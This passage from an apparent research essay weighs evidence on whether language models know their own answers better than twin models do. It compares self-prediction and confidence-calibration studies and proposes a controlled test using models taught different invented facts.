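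Twin models, which learned from the same text, are the right comparison, but any advantage from self-knowledge is hard to detect because they will prefer the same sentence in most pairs. That leaves few cases where self-knowledge would help. Song and colleagues excluded pairs on which more than 95% of the models agreed, but the twins could still have agreed on most of the remaining pairs.

Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers the objection. They took a model that could predict itself and trained it to behave differently, without telling it anything about its new behaviour. Its predictions then followed the new behaviour, not the old. The two versions of the model are closely related, so similarity is a less convincing explanation here.

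The two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest. Before Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict their own responses, the models did no better than a rule of always guessing the most common response. Song and colleagues tested only models without such training. Even the trained models failed when they had to predict a feature of a long reply, such as a story. Predicting the second character of an answer is also a different ability from knowing whether the answer is true.

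### What a decisive test needs

Most of these results could be true of the same model. Suppose its judgement combines the apparent difficulty of the question, which any model can assess, with a weaker signal of how settled its own answer is. Its "yes" and "no" replies would then mostly follow the question's difficulty, as other models' replies do. A small encoder could predict many of its errors, especially when some subjects are easy and others are hard. After controls for difficulty, a weak correlation would remain, more with the consistency of the model's answers than with their correctness.

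The evidence fits less well with the stronger claim that models report only a shared sense of difficulty. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, each was slightly more confident about the questions that only it could answer. If one group of questions had looked easier, both models would have been more confident about that group. However, both models had been trained to predict their own success, and the comparison covered only one pair.

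A decisive test would extend this design by taking two models that are equally accurate overall and using only the questions that exactly one of them gets right. For each question, the experimenter would check whether the model that was right was also more confident, after adjusting for any general difference in caution. If confidence depended only on the question, the model that was right would be more confident half the time.

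The questions should also come from the same subjects. Otherwise, a model that had learned it was good at medicine and bad at law could pass without being able to tell whether it remembered a particular fact. Researchers could teach two copies of a model different invented facts about the same people, such as birthplaces to one copy and professions to the other. Both copies would recognise every name and see equally difficult questions. If each copy were still more confident about the facts it had learned, the difference would have to come from the model. None of these studies included that experiment.
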